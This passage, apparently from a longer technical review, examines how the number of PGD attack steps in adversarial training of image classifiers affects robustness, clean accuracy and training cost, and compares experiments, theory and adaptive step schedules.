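| Attacked pictures only | 35.9% | 36.8% | 38.2% | 39.2% |
| Clean and attacked, shared normalization | 0.0% | 3.2% | 13.6% | 20.9% |
| Clean and attacked, shared normalization, logit pairing | 0.3% | 3.3% | 19.2% | 23.0% |
| Clean and attacked, separate normalization | 31.2% | 32.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Clean and attacked, separate normalization, logit pairing | 32.9% | 33.9% | 35.8% | 35.3% |

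Going from 30 steps to 5 reduced robustness by 3.3 points in standard adversarial training and by 2.4 to 7.1 points in mixed training with separate normalization. Mixed training with shared normalization lost nearly all its robustness. Xie and Yuille attribute this to clean and attacked pictures producing different means and variances inside the network, which a single set of normalization layers can't fit. The collapse did not happen at ε = 8/255, and other researchers have successfully mixed clean and attacked pictures on smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10, so it may be limited to large perturbation budgets on large datasets.

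These results help explain why an independent study later measured an accuracy of 0% for the original work on logit pairing, which used 10-step training on ImageNet. Xie and Yuille trained seven 10-step versions with different optimizers, learning rates, starting points and networks. All seven scored between 0.7% and 3.3% under the 2,000-step attack, while a 30-step version scored 23.0%.

A 10-step test would not have shown the difference, because mixed training with shared normalization and no logit pairing scored 56.6% on that test with 10 attack steps in training and 56.2% with 30.

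Changing the normalization can also make up for having fewer steps. Batch normalization usually uses each batch's own statistics in training and stored averages in testing. Xie and Yuille switched to the stored averages for the last 10 of their 110 training epochs, without extra computation. Accuracy after standard 10-step training rose from 36.8% to 39.2%, the same as 30-step training had achieved without the change and with almost three times as many passes.

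### From 5 to 40 steps on unbalanced data

*TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent sweep on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which some classes have many more pictures than others. Its method trains a ResNet-18 normally for 40 epochs and then adversarially for another 60, with a loss that gives more weight to classes the network does badly on.

| K | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
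|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.86% | 22.70% | 19.77% | 54 |
| 10 | 74.25% | 35.11% | 31.17% | 85 |
| 20 | 73.27% | 36.62% | 31.36% | – |
| 30 | 73.24% | 37.55% | 33.17% | 208 |
| 40 | 73.89% | 36.43% | 32.20% | 270 |

Training time per epoch grew almost exactly linearly with the number of steps, at about 23 seconds plus 6.2 seconds per step. Going from 5 to 10 steps added 31 seconds per epoch and 11.4 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Going from 10 to 40 steps added 185 seconds per epoch and 1.0 point.

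Much of the poor result at five steps is probably because the attack can't reach the largest change the test allows. Wang and colleagues give 2/255 as their general step size, but their 10-step row is identical to the 1/255 row in a separate comparison of step sizes, so the whole sweep probably used 1/255. The attack starts very close to the clean picture, so five steps of that size would change each pixel value by at most about 5 of the 8 levels allowed. Ten steps are enough to reach that limit.

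Differences beyond ten steps are harder to interpret. Two results in the paper for 10-step training with a step size of 2/255 are 30.57% and 31.05% under AutoAttack, although the stated settings are the same. Variation of half a point between runs would easily hide the 0.19-point difference between 10 and 20 steps. The two-point gain at 30 steps is more convincing, but training with 40 steps keeps only half of it. Wang and colleagues recommend ten steps as a compromise between robustness and time.

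### The cost to clean accuracy

Networks trained with more attack steps usually label fewer unaltered pictures correctly:

| Experiment | Steps | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2 to 16 | −1.9 | +3.6 |
| Gowal and colleagues, extra data | 2 to 16 | −1.6 | +4.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Wide ResNet-34 | 3 to 10 | −2.8 | +7.9 |
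| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 3 to 10 | −3.4 | +9.1 |
| Xie and Yuille, attacked pictures only | 5 to 30 | −4.7 | +3.3 |
| Xie and Yuille, separate normalization | 5 to 30 | −4.9 | +7.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, long-tailed CIFAR-10 | 5 to 40 | −5.0 | +12.4 |

The robust accuracies come from different tests, so the gains are not directly comparable across experiments. In standard adversarial training on ImageNet, the additional steps lowered clean accuracy by more than they raised robust accuracy. MNIST is an exception to the general pattern that more steps lower clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' networks labelled 99.43% of clean digits correctly after 5-step training and 99.49% after 40-step training.

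Clean accuracy is also noisy. Without extra data, it varied by ±1.20 points across Gowal and colleagues' ten 10-step runs, five times as much as robust accuracy. Its decline from 2 to 16 steps was less than twice that spread. With extra data, clean accuracy varied by only ±0.25 points and fell at every increase from 2 to 16 steps, so the decline is much clearer.

This loss complicates the choice of K, because some users would prefer a network trained with few steps, which is less robust but more accurate on ordinary pictures. Other changes to training, such as a larger perturbation budget, also trade clean accuracy for robustness. Gowal and colleagues trained with a budget of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255, still with 10 steps, and tested at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose by 1.0 point and clean accuracy fell by 1.3. A fairer comparison of step counts would adjust the training budget until the networks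 had the same clean accuracy and then compare their robustness. None of these sweeps did this, so some of the apparent benefit of more steps could come from giving up clean accuracy.

### Other uses of the same computation

Gowal and colleagues also varied many other settings of their 10-step baseline, which makes it possible to compare extra steps with other ways of spending the computation:

| Change to the 10-step baseline | Training cost | Gain in robust accuracy (points) | Gain with extra data (points) |
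|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps instead of 10 | 1.5 times | +0.51 | +0.46 |
| Training budget of 9.6/255 | the same | +1.01 | +0.36 |
| Weight averaging | about the same | +1.30 | +0.73 |
| Larger network (46 layers, 1.5 times as wide) | about 3 times | +1.94 | +2.15 |
| Twice as many epochs | 2 times | −0.64 | −1.43 |
| 500,000 extra pictures | about 1.3 times | +7.61 | – |

Weight averaging, which tests a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones, needs no additional passes and improved robustness more than adding six attack steps did. Pan and Yao measured an even larger benefit in 10-step PGD-style training on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% for 1% more training time. The larger network had a smaller advantage over extra steps. Without extra data, it gained about 1.1 points for each doubling of training time, against 0.8 for going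 from 10 to 16 steps. But larger networks and more data can keep improving robustness after extra steps have stopped helping. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the attack at 10 steps of 2/255 and reached 74% under AutoAttack with larger networks and hundreds of millions of generated images.

When computation is too limited for the full baseline, training can use fewer steps or fewer epochs. Gowal and colleagues reached 49.89% with 100 epochs of 10-step training, equivalent to 1,100 single-pass epochs, and 47.91% with 200 epochs of 4-step training, equivalent to 1,000. Cutting epochs was therefore about two points better than cutting steps. At roughly half that computation, the advantage disappeared, with 47.25% for 50 epochs of 10-step training and 47.75% for 200 epochs of 2-step training.

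## Why a few steps come close to the worst case

The first few attack steps provide most of the robustness because adversarial training leaves the loss almost linear inside the allowed box. FGSM's single step is optimal on a linear loss, so more steps help only where the loss curves enough to flip the sign of the gradient for some pixel value.

### An example with two pixel values

Suppose an attacker can change two pixel values by amounts a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the loss is

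```
L(a, b) = a + 0.2b − 0.5ab
```

The last term makes the effect of each change depend on the other. The gradient is 1 − 0.5b for a and 0.2 − 0.5a for b. Both are positive at the clean picture, so one full sign step moves to (1, 1). The linear terms alone would give a loss of 1.2 there, but the actual loss is 0.7, because raising b increases the loss only while a is below 0.4.

Steps of 0.5 correct the mistake:

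| Step | Gradient before the step | Position after the step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.475 |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.05) | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (1, −0.3) | (1, −0.5) | 1.15 |
| 4 | (1.25, −0.3) | (1, −1) | 1.3 |
| 5 | (1.5, −0.3) | (1, −1) | 1.3 |

The fourth step reaches the true maximum, and the fifth adds nothing. The second step already moves b in the right direction, and the next two continue that way to the edge. With a step size of 2, the attack would reach the maximum in two steps, moving first to (1, 1) and then to (1, −1).

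One step can be enough even when the loss isn't perfectly linear. If we replace the coefficient 0.5 with c, the loss is 1.2 − c at (1, 1) and 0.8 + c at (1, −1), so one full sign step is optimal whenever c is 0.2 or less.

In this example, the later steps help by finding a better corner of the box. An experiment in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* suggests that the same is true of real networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran 10-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 but moved every finished perturbation to a corner, where FGSM perturbations also lie. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary 10-step training and 0.00% for FGSM training. The multi-step attack's advantage therefore came from its choice of corner, not from using the interior of the box.

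### Measuring the departure from linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined a measure of how far the loss departs from its linear approximation:

```
γ(ε, x) = max over δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε  of  | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x) |
```

In the two-pixel example, γ is 0.5, the largest value of |0.5ab|. γ also limits how far a one-step attack can fall short of the maximum loss. The loss at the worst perturbation exceeds its linear prediction by at most γ. FGSM, which takes one full sign step, picks the perturbation with the highest linear prediction, and its actual loss is below that prediction by at most γ. FGSM therefore comes within 2γ of the true maximum. In the example, this bound is 1.0 and the actual shortfall is 0.6.

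Qin and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tracked γ on the training images. They then tested each network with a strong attack that targets every wrong class in turn.

| Training steps K | γ during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order of 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | order of 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | order of 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
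| 8 | order of 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | order of 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

For scale, a network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. If γ is 0.1, one sign step gets within 0.2 of the maximum loss, so longer attacks can add at most 0.2. If γ is 10, the bound allows almost any shortfall. The true values of γ may be somewhat higher than these, because Qin and colleagues had to search for the maximum in its definition with a 50-step attack, which can miss it.

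Going from 4 to 16 steps added only 0.23 points of robust accuracy. The same increase added 3.4 points in the sweep by Gowal and colleagues, partly because the reach of their attack also grew. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a small CIFAR-10 network with 10 to 40 steps of size ε/6 and found little or no gain from using more than 10. Twelve steps of that size can cross the whole box, so even their 10-step attack could cross most of it.

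The jump between two and four steps is not a general rule. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step training reached 48.43%. They say the difference is probably because their learning-rate schedule acts like early stopping and because they used ordinary sign steps, whereas Qin and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size.

### How training flattens the loss

A few steps are enough because the loss is nearly linear. This explanation is circular, since training the network against an attack with enough steps is what made the loss nearly linear.

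The two-pixel example shows how this can happen if c is a weight that training can adjust. An FGSM attack always lands on (1, 1), where the loss is 1.2 − c, so training against it pushes c up. At c = 1 the loss at the FGSM point has fallen to 0.2, while the true maximum has risen to 1.8. This is gradient masking produced by the training itself. The loss at the true maximum, (1, −1), is 0.8 + c, so training against an attack that finds this point pushes c down. At c = 0.2 the two corners tie at a loss of 1.0, and from then on a one-step attack finds as high a loss as a multi-step attack.

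A network can look nearly linear for a while even when training does not enforce linearity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that during FGSM training, the average PGD loss stayed within 5% of the average FGSM loss until catastrophic overfitting began.

Qin and colleagues also tested the idea by penalizing curvature directly. Their method trains on clean pictures and adds γ to the loss, using a short search to find the point where the linear approximation is worst. With two search steps, it reached 44.50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while two-step adversarial training of the same architecture reached 0.00%. The trained model's γ values on test pictures were similar to those after 20-step adversarial training. With one search step, robust accuracy was 1.60%.

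On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, a version with an additional penalty on the gradient reached 47.00% with two steps and took 7 hours. Adversarial training with 30 steps reached 39.70% and took 36 hours on the same hardware. This is good evidence that a flatter loss reduces the number of steps needed, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect, because the method also uses clean pictures instead of attacked ones in the main part of the loss.

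*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) compared the values in a CIFAR-10 network's last hidden layer with their linear approximation as the perturbation grew. After adversarial training, the approximation stayed accurate for perturbations up to about the size of the training budget, even in the directions an attack would choose. A normally trained network was much less linear.

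A network with linear outputs can still have a curved loss, because the loss combines the scores of all ten classes. The same paper compares PGD to the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix to find the direction the matrix stretches most. One multiplication usually gives a poor approximation, which is another reason a second or third step can help.

### Different starts reach similar losses

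On a curved loss, an attack can get stuck at a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest in the box. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five pictures from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each picture, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. In shorter trials with 20 starts, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps.

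The attacks found different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the box. On a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the clean image, which a good attack on a linear loss would never do.

If most maxima are about equally high, a short attack only has to climb the nearest one, so a few steps can be enough even where the loss isn't close to linear. This also fits the steady results from training with one random start per picture. But ten pictures are too few to rule out a minority of pictures on which some maxima are much higher than others, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

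### What an imperfect attack does to the weight update

Training needs the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights, but it computes the gradient at whatever perturbation the attack returns. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which these are the same. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss in the box. The set of allowed perturbations must be closed and bounded, as the box is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights must exist and vary continuously with both the weights and the perturbation. If a single perturbation δ* gives the highest loss, then

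```
∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)
```

Changing the weights may also move the worst perturbation, but the theorem shows that this movement does not affect the gradient, so training can treat δ* as a constant.

When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the slope of the worst-case loss φ in any direction is the largest of the loss's slopes in that direction at those perturbations. Mądry and colleagues concluded that stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample.

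*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the best direction for updating the weights depends on all of them. Suppose two perturbations have losses u + 3v and u − 3v, where the weights u and v start at zero. A step of size η against the gradient of the first loss changes the weights to (−η, −3η). The first loss falls to −10η, but the second rises to 8η, so the worst-case loss increases. Lowering u alone would have reduced both losses.

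Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that takes several perturbations into account, and on CIFAR-10, networks trained with it gained robustness faster early in training. But they also reported that PGD training still does better on networks with batch normalization and ReLU, a common component that sets negative values to zero. They said that current theory can't explain this.

A more common problem is that the attack stops before it reaches any maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a perturbation far from optimal can give a misleading weight gradient.

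The two-pixel example shows how misleading it can be. The gradient of the loss with respect to c is −ab. At the true maximum it is +1, so training should lower c. The 0.5-step attack gives these values if it stops early:

| Attack stops after | Gradient with respect to c | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −0.25 | raises c, the wrong direction |
| 2 steps | 0 | leaves c unchanged |
| 3 steps | +0.5 | lowers c at half the correct rate |
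| 4 steps | +1 | lowers c at the correct rate |

An attack that falls short of the maximum can therefore still improve the network, as it does here after three steps. Mądry and colleagues made a related argument for attacks that end on a local maximum. Such a point is the maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update still lowers the loss at that adversarial example. The argument doesn't show that the network is protected in the rest of the box.

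### Convergence guarantees

With stronger assumptions, theory can bound the damage from an imperfect attack. Wang, Ma and colleagues proved that

```
average over T updates of ‖∇φ‖²  ≤  C/√T  +  2M²e/μ
```

where φ is now the worst-case loss averaged over the training set. The error e is their convergence score, an estimate of how much loss the attack could still gain. M limits how fast the weight gradient changes as the picture changes, μ measures how strongly the loss curves downwards around its maximum, and C depends on noise and the starting point. Longer training shrinks the first term but not the second, so an imperfect attack leaves a floor that only a better attack can lower.

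*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) linked this floor to the number of steps. For an attack that computes a full gradient at every step, the paper's bound on the attack's error shrinks by a constant factor with each step. If that factor were one half, four steps would leave a sixteenth of the original error and ten steps about a thousandth. Later steps would therefore gain less than earlier ones, as they do in practice.

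Both proofs assume that the loss is strongly concave in the box, meaning that it has a single, rounded peak, but Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks with dips between them. The assumption also fails for a linear loss, where μ is zero and the floor in the bound becomes infinite, even though a single sign step finds the maximum exactly. Seidman and colleagues also exclude ReLU networks, which most of the experiments used. The theorems show that an imperfect attack need not ruin training, but they can't be used to work out how many steps a real network needs.

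### Pictures on which a stronger search still wins

Finding the exact worst-case perturbation for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. Stronger attacks on trained networks keep finding perturbations that shorter attacks missed.

On their MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy under 40-step PGD from one random start and 90.4% from 20 starts. So for 2.8% of the pictures, whether the attack succeeded depended on the starting point. This can happen even if the final losses are similar, because a small difference is enough to change the label of a picture near the boundary between two classes.

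Qin and colleagues found larger differences on CIFAR-10 when they tested networks with three attacks:

| Attack | Adversarially trained network | Network trained with the linearity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sign steps | 56.76% | 54.24% |
| 200 steps from 20 starts, any wrong class | 53.96% | 52.99% |
| 200 steps from 20 starts, each wrong class in turn | 48.79% | 51.13% |

The last two attacks are both designed to increase the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one. For at least 5% of the test pictures, the third attack found a perturbation that caused a misclassification and the second did not. The second attack therefore missed higher maxima on those pictures, even with 200 steps from 20 different starts. The accuracies don't show how much higher the loss was.

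The network trained for linearity lost 3.1 points from the weakest attack to the strongest, while the adversarially trained one lost 8.0. One would expect this difference if curvature makes perturbations harder for the weaker attacks to find.

### Larger perturbation budgets

The loss is harder to keep linear in a larger box. In the two-pixel example, the linear terms grow in proportion to the budget, but the curved term grows with the square of the budget. One sign step is exactly optimal when the budget is 0.4 or less. When the budget is 2, one sign step reaches a loss of only 0.4, while the true maximum is 3.6.

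Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that, on CIFAR-10, training with one, two or ten steps gave almost the same robustness up to ε = 6/255. At larger budgets the results diverged, and even two-step training eventually collapsed. At 16/255, one-step training with a random start reached 22.24% robust accuracy, using weights saved before the collapse, while 10-step training reached 30.65%. Penalties that encourage linearity can improve robustness at large budgets, as *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes, but they add computation.

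The ImageNet experiments of Qin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their linearity method used two search steps at a budget of 4/255 but ten at 16/255, where its robust accuracy was 6.1%. A published network trained with 30-step attacks reached 6.3%. At that budget, the attack could add faint objects to a white background and erase parts of the scene, so Qin and colleagues questioned whether a network should be expected to resist it.

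The MNIST budget of 0.3 is larger still, at almost a third of the full pixel range. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their trained network had learned to threshold its input, discarding pixel values below a certain level. The gradient is zero below the threshold, so it gives no direction for changing those pixels. This probably helps explain why different starting points for the attack made a noticeable difference on MNIST. The network's robustness in this case came from a strongly non-linear response.

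## Changing the number of steps during training or between images

Standard PGD-K training runs K attack steps on every image in every epoch. Several methods lower the average by running fewer steps early in training, or by stopping early on images where the attack quickly fools the model. In the experiments with the best timing measurements, starting the attack late cut training time by almost half with no loss of measured robustness. Stopping early on individual images reduces training time by a smaller fraction than it reduces the number of steps, and it lowers robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

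### Raising K as the network improves

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) divided training into lessons. Lesson 0 used clean pictures, lesson 1 a one-step attack, and so on up to seven steps on CIFAR-10. After each epoch they tested the network on held-out pictures against every attack used so far. When accuracy had not improved for 10 epochs, they restored the best weights and added a step. If all eight lessons lasted equally long, the attack would average 3.5 steps, and the average number of passes per update would be 4.5, compared with 8 with seven steps throughout, not counting the tests between epochs.

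They found that the curriculum alone shortened training considerably but did not make the network more robust, partly because the network forgot what it had learned earlier. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the network resisted 6-step attacks almost perfectly after training on 7-step attacks. After it trained on 9-step attacks, its accuracy against the same 6-step attacks was below 10%. They therefore mixed images attacked with every step count used so far into each batch. They also rounded each pixel value to one of 16 levels before it entered the network.

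The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that a ResNet-50 still labelled correctly after a whole set of attacks, including PGD with up to 100 steps:

| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Curriculum | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Curriculum with mixed batches | 2.85% | 65.93% |

Mixed batches raised accuracy against attacks of up to seven steps from 67.48% to 73.36%, but accuracy against the full set of attacks was close to zero. This may be because the training attack starts from the clean image and takes steps of size ε/K, so each step count produces only one point per image. The network can then learn to resist those few points and little else.

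The 65.93% depends on the rounding, which probably masks gradients because small changes in the input don't change a rounded value. Wang and colleagues later tested curriculum training on a Wide ResNet and measured 46.06% under 20-step PGD, about the same as the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' network, but with clean accuracy ten points lower. The reason to raise K gradually is therefore to save passes rather than to gain robustness.

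### Starting with clean pictures

A simpler schedule starts training without the attack. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, tested an adversarially trained network on images perturbed to fool its own earlier versions. It classified images perturbed against versions from the first epochs almost as well as clean images. The perturbations became much more harmful only around the first cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

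Delayed adversarial training trains on clean images until the training loss levels off, meaning it comes within a set percentage of its average over the preceding epochs. Every later epoch uses the full attack, with 10 steps on CIFAR and 40 on MNIST.

| Network and data | Hours, standard | Hours, delayed | Robust accuracy, standard | Robust accuracy, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 48.5% | 49.7% |
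| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 37.0% | 40.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Small network, MNIST | 2.2 | 1.9 | 91.4% | 91.9% |

A fully clean run of the Wide ResNet took 2.2 hours, so the times in the table imply a switch to adversarial training at about epoch 86 of 155. Switching after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, hurt both clean and robust accuracy, which limits the saving to about 55% of training time on that schedule. On a shorter schedule, delaying the attack cut training from 9.5 to 6.8 hours, a saving of only 28%.

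The gains in robust accuracy may come mostly from less overfitting rather than from any benefit of clean pictures. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) shows that robust accuracy on test pictures peaks and then declines if adversarial training continues. Keeping the best weights from an ordinary PGD run matched newer methods such as TRADES, which trains on clean pictures and penalizes differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked versions. Delayed training leaves fewer adversarial epochs in which to overfit. Gupta and colleagues got their best result, 53.6%, by combining the delay with stopping soon after the first learning-rate cut. That run took 4.1 hours and, by the same arithmetic, included only about 30 adversarial epochs. Standard training with the same stopping rule took 10.9 hours and reached 49.2%.

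All these figures come from 10-step PGD on CIFAR and 40-step PGD on MNIST. Under 100-step PGD, the Wide ResNet trained for the full schedule kept its small lead, 47.4% to 46.5%.

### Stopping at a convergence score

The number of steps is an imperfect measure of an attack's strength, because the same ten steps may reach a maximum on one picture and fall short on another. Wang and colleagues instead measure how close each perturbation is to a maximum. With g as the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation δ, their convergence score is

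```
c(δ) = max over δ′ in the box of  g · (δ′ − δ)
     = ε · Σ|gᵢ|  −  Σ δᵢgᵢ
```

The first term, ε · Σ|gᵢ|, is the largest value of g · δ′ in the box, reached when every pixel value is at the edge that matches the sign of its gradient. The second term is the value at the current perturbation. Their difference estimates how much further the attack could raise the loss if the loss were linear. A pixel value contributes nothing if it is already at the matching edge or has zero gradient, and it contributes most, 2ε|gᵢ|, if it is at the opposite edge.

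For the earlier two-pixel loss, a + 0.2b − 0.5ab, attacked in steps of 0.5, the score falls as follows:

| Steps taken | Position | Score | Loss still to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.825 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

After one step, the score is too low because the gradient there doesn't account for the curvature ahead. A score of zero doesn't prove that the attack has found the highest loss, since every local maximum in the box also scores zero, as does a network with fully masked gradients. Calculating the score adds little work because the next attack step needs the same gradient.

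Dynamic training stops the attack on a picture once its score falls below a threshold, which shrinks as training proceeds:

```
threshold at epoch t = max( 0.5 · (1 − t/100), 0 )
```

These are the CIFAR-10 settings, with 120 epochs and at most ten steps. The threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100, after which almost every picture gets all ten steps. (The comparison in the published pseudocode is the wrong way round, as its own comment makes clear.)

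On a small CIFAR-10 network, dynamic training raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 40.02% to 42.40% and clean accuracy from 66.31% to 72.17%. Gupta and colleagues point out that dynamic training was meant to improve accuracy, not to reduce computation.

### Why weak attacks are enough early but not late

Wang and colleagues tested the idea separately by replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs of training. This improved both final robustness and the convergence of the PGD attack later in training.

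Early in training, the weights change quickly, so the worst perturbation for the current network soon stops being the worst. Gupta and colleagues' test with old perturbations is direct evidence of this. Many later updates can also correct a poor one made at this stage. Near the end, the learning rate is low and the weights hardly change. If the attack misses a harmful perturbation then, few updates remain to fix the weakness, and a stronger attack can find it in testing.

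It is less clear that strong attacks do harm early in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that such attacks may push the network towards overly complex features. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tried a different gentle start, raising the perturbation budget from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. This made little difference to accuracy under AutoAttack, which was between 48.17% and 48.48%, compared with 48.51% for the full budget throughout.

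### Stopping soon after an image is misclassified

Friendly adversarial training, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed, sets the number of steps for each picture by checking the network's answer:

```
δ ← 0;  r ← τ
repeat up to K times:
    if the network mislabels x + δ:
        if r = 0: stop
        r ← r − 1
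    δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, +ε)
```

The setting τ is the number of extra steps after the first misclassification. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the total number of steps as min(t + τ, K), where t is the step at which the network first misclassifies the image and K is the maximum. With K = 10 and τ = 2, an image first misclassified after three steps gets five steps, one that is never misclassified gets ten, and one that is misclassified before the attack starts gets two. With τ = K, the method is ordinary PGD training.

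The reasoning is that a full attack can push a picture so far past the boundary between two classes that the network's internal representation of it falls among those of the other class. The network then has to separate thoroughly mixed examples. Stopping early leaves the picture just over the boundary, where training on it can still correct the boundary's position.

Zhang and colleagues varied τ from 0 to 10 on two CIFAR-10 networks, with five runs per setting. Robust accuracy rose until τ reached about 2 and then levelled off, while clean accuracy kept falling. They recommend values from 0 to 3.

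The average number of backward passes per picture was well below ten at first and climbed during training, with small jumps whenever the learning rate fell. The climb follows from the rule, because a more robust network takes more steps to fool. Once the network withstands the 10-step attack on half of its training pictures, those pictures take all ten steps. With τ = 2, the others take at least two, so the average can't be lower than six.

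### Why skipped steps save less time

The images in a batch go through the attack together, so the batch runs for as many steps as its slowest image needs. If only 5% of images needed all ten steps, a batch of 128 would still have a 99.9% chance of containing at least one of them. If finished images stay in the batch, nearly every batch therefore runs for ten steps, and the method saves almost no time.

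The program can remove finished pictures from the batch. If half of a 128-picture batch stops after two of ten steps, only 64 pictures go through the other eight. That cuts the attack's work by 40%, but it cuts the time by 40% only if a pass over 64 pictures takes half as long as a pass over 128. Smaller batches often leave part of the processor idle, so the time falls by less than 40%.

Removing images from the batch also changes the attack if batch normalization uses the current batch's statistics. Using stored averages avoids this. Pang and colleagues found that using them during the attack raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.52% to 83.48% and left its AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged.

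Delayed training avoids both difficulties because it skips the attack for entire batches. Switching at epoch 86 saves 50% of the passes by the K + 1 rule, and the measured time fell by 47%.

### More robustness or a different trade-off?

Zhang and colleagues compared friendly training with published results for similar Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. The margin attack in the last column tries to raise the highest wrong score above the correct one:

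| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly, ε = 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, ε = 16/255 in training | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

At the usual budget, friendly training appears to add two points of clean accuracy with no downside. Doubling the training budget seems to replace that gain with a gain in robustness.

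Pang and colleagues checked the method with AutoAttack on a ResNet-18, raising τ by one at two points during training:

| Epochs at which τ rises | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Friendly training lowers robust accuracy by less than a point under 10-step PGD, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy rises by 3.2 to 4.0 points, or 1.2 to 2.1 points for each point of robustness lost under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues' change of training budget traded the two at a similar rate, about 1.3 points of clean accuracy per point of robustness. Much of the benefit of friendly training therefore looks like a trade of robustness for clean accuracy that a smaller training budget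 could also produce, although friendly training needs fewer steps.

The standard network in Zhang and colleagues' comparison was also a weak baseline. Pang and colleagues trained a similar Wide ResNet with ordinary PGD and a stronger penalty on large weights. It reached 86.07% clean accuracy and 52.19% under AutoAttack, while the best friendly network in the table scored 49.86% on an easier test.

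*Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2022) instead ends the attack when the loss reaches a chosen minimum. Two misclassified pictures can have very different losses, so stopping at a set loss controls the attack's strength more directly.

### Sorting the pictures before the attack

*BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets the number of steps in advance, so pictures with the same step count can be attacked together. It sorts each batch into pictures that the network already mislabels, pictures near the decision boundary that an attack would probably cause it to mislabel, and pictures that would probably withstand an attack.

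They trained a small MNIST network with up to seven attack steps, giving one group of pictures at a time no steps to see which groups matter. The baseline, with seven steps for every picture, reached 90.6% robust accuracy. Accuracy stayed below 40% when the boundary pictures got no steps. It was up to one percentage point above the baseline when the mislabelled pictures got none, and 89.2% when the resistant pictures got none. This suggests that friendly training allocates its steps poorly, since it gives the most to the resistant pictures.

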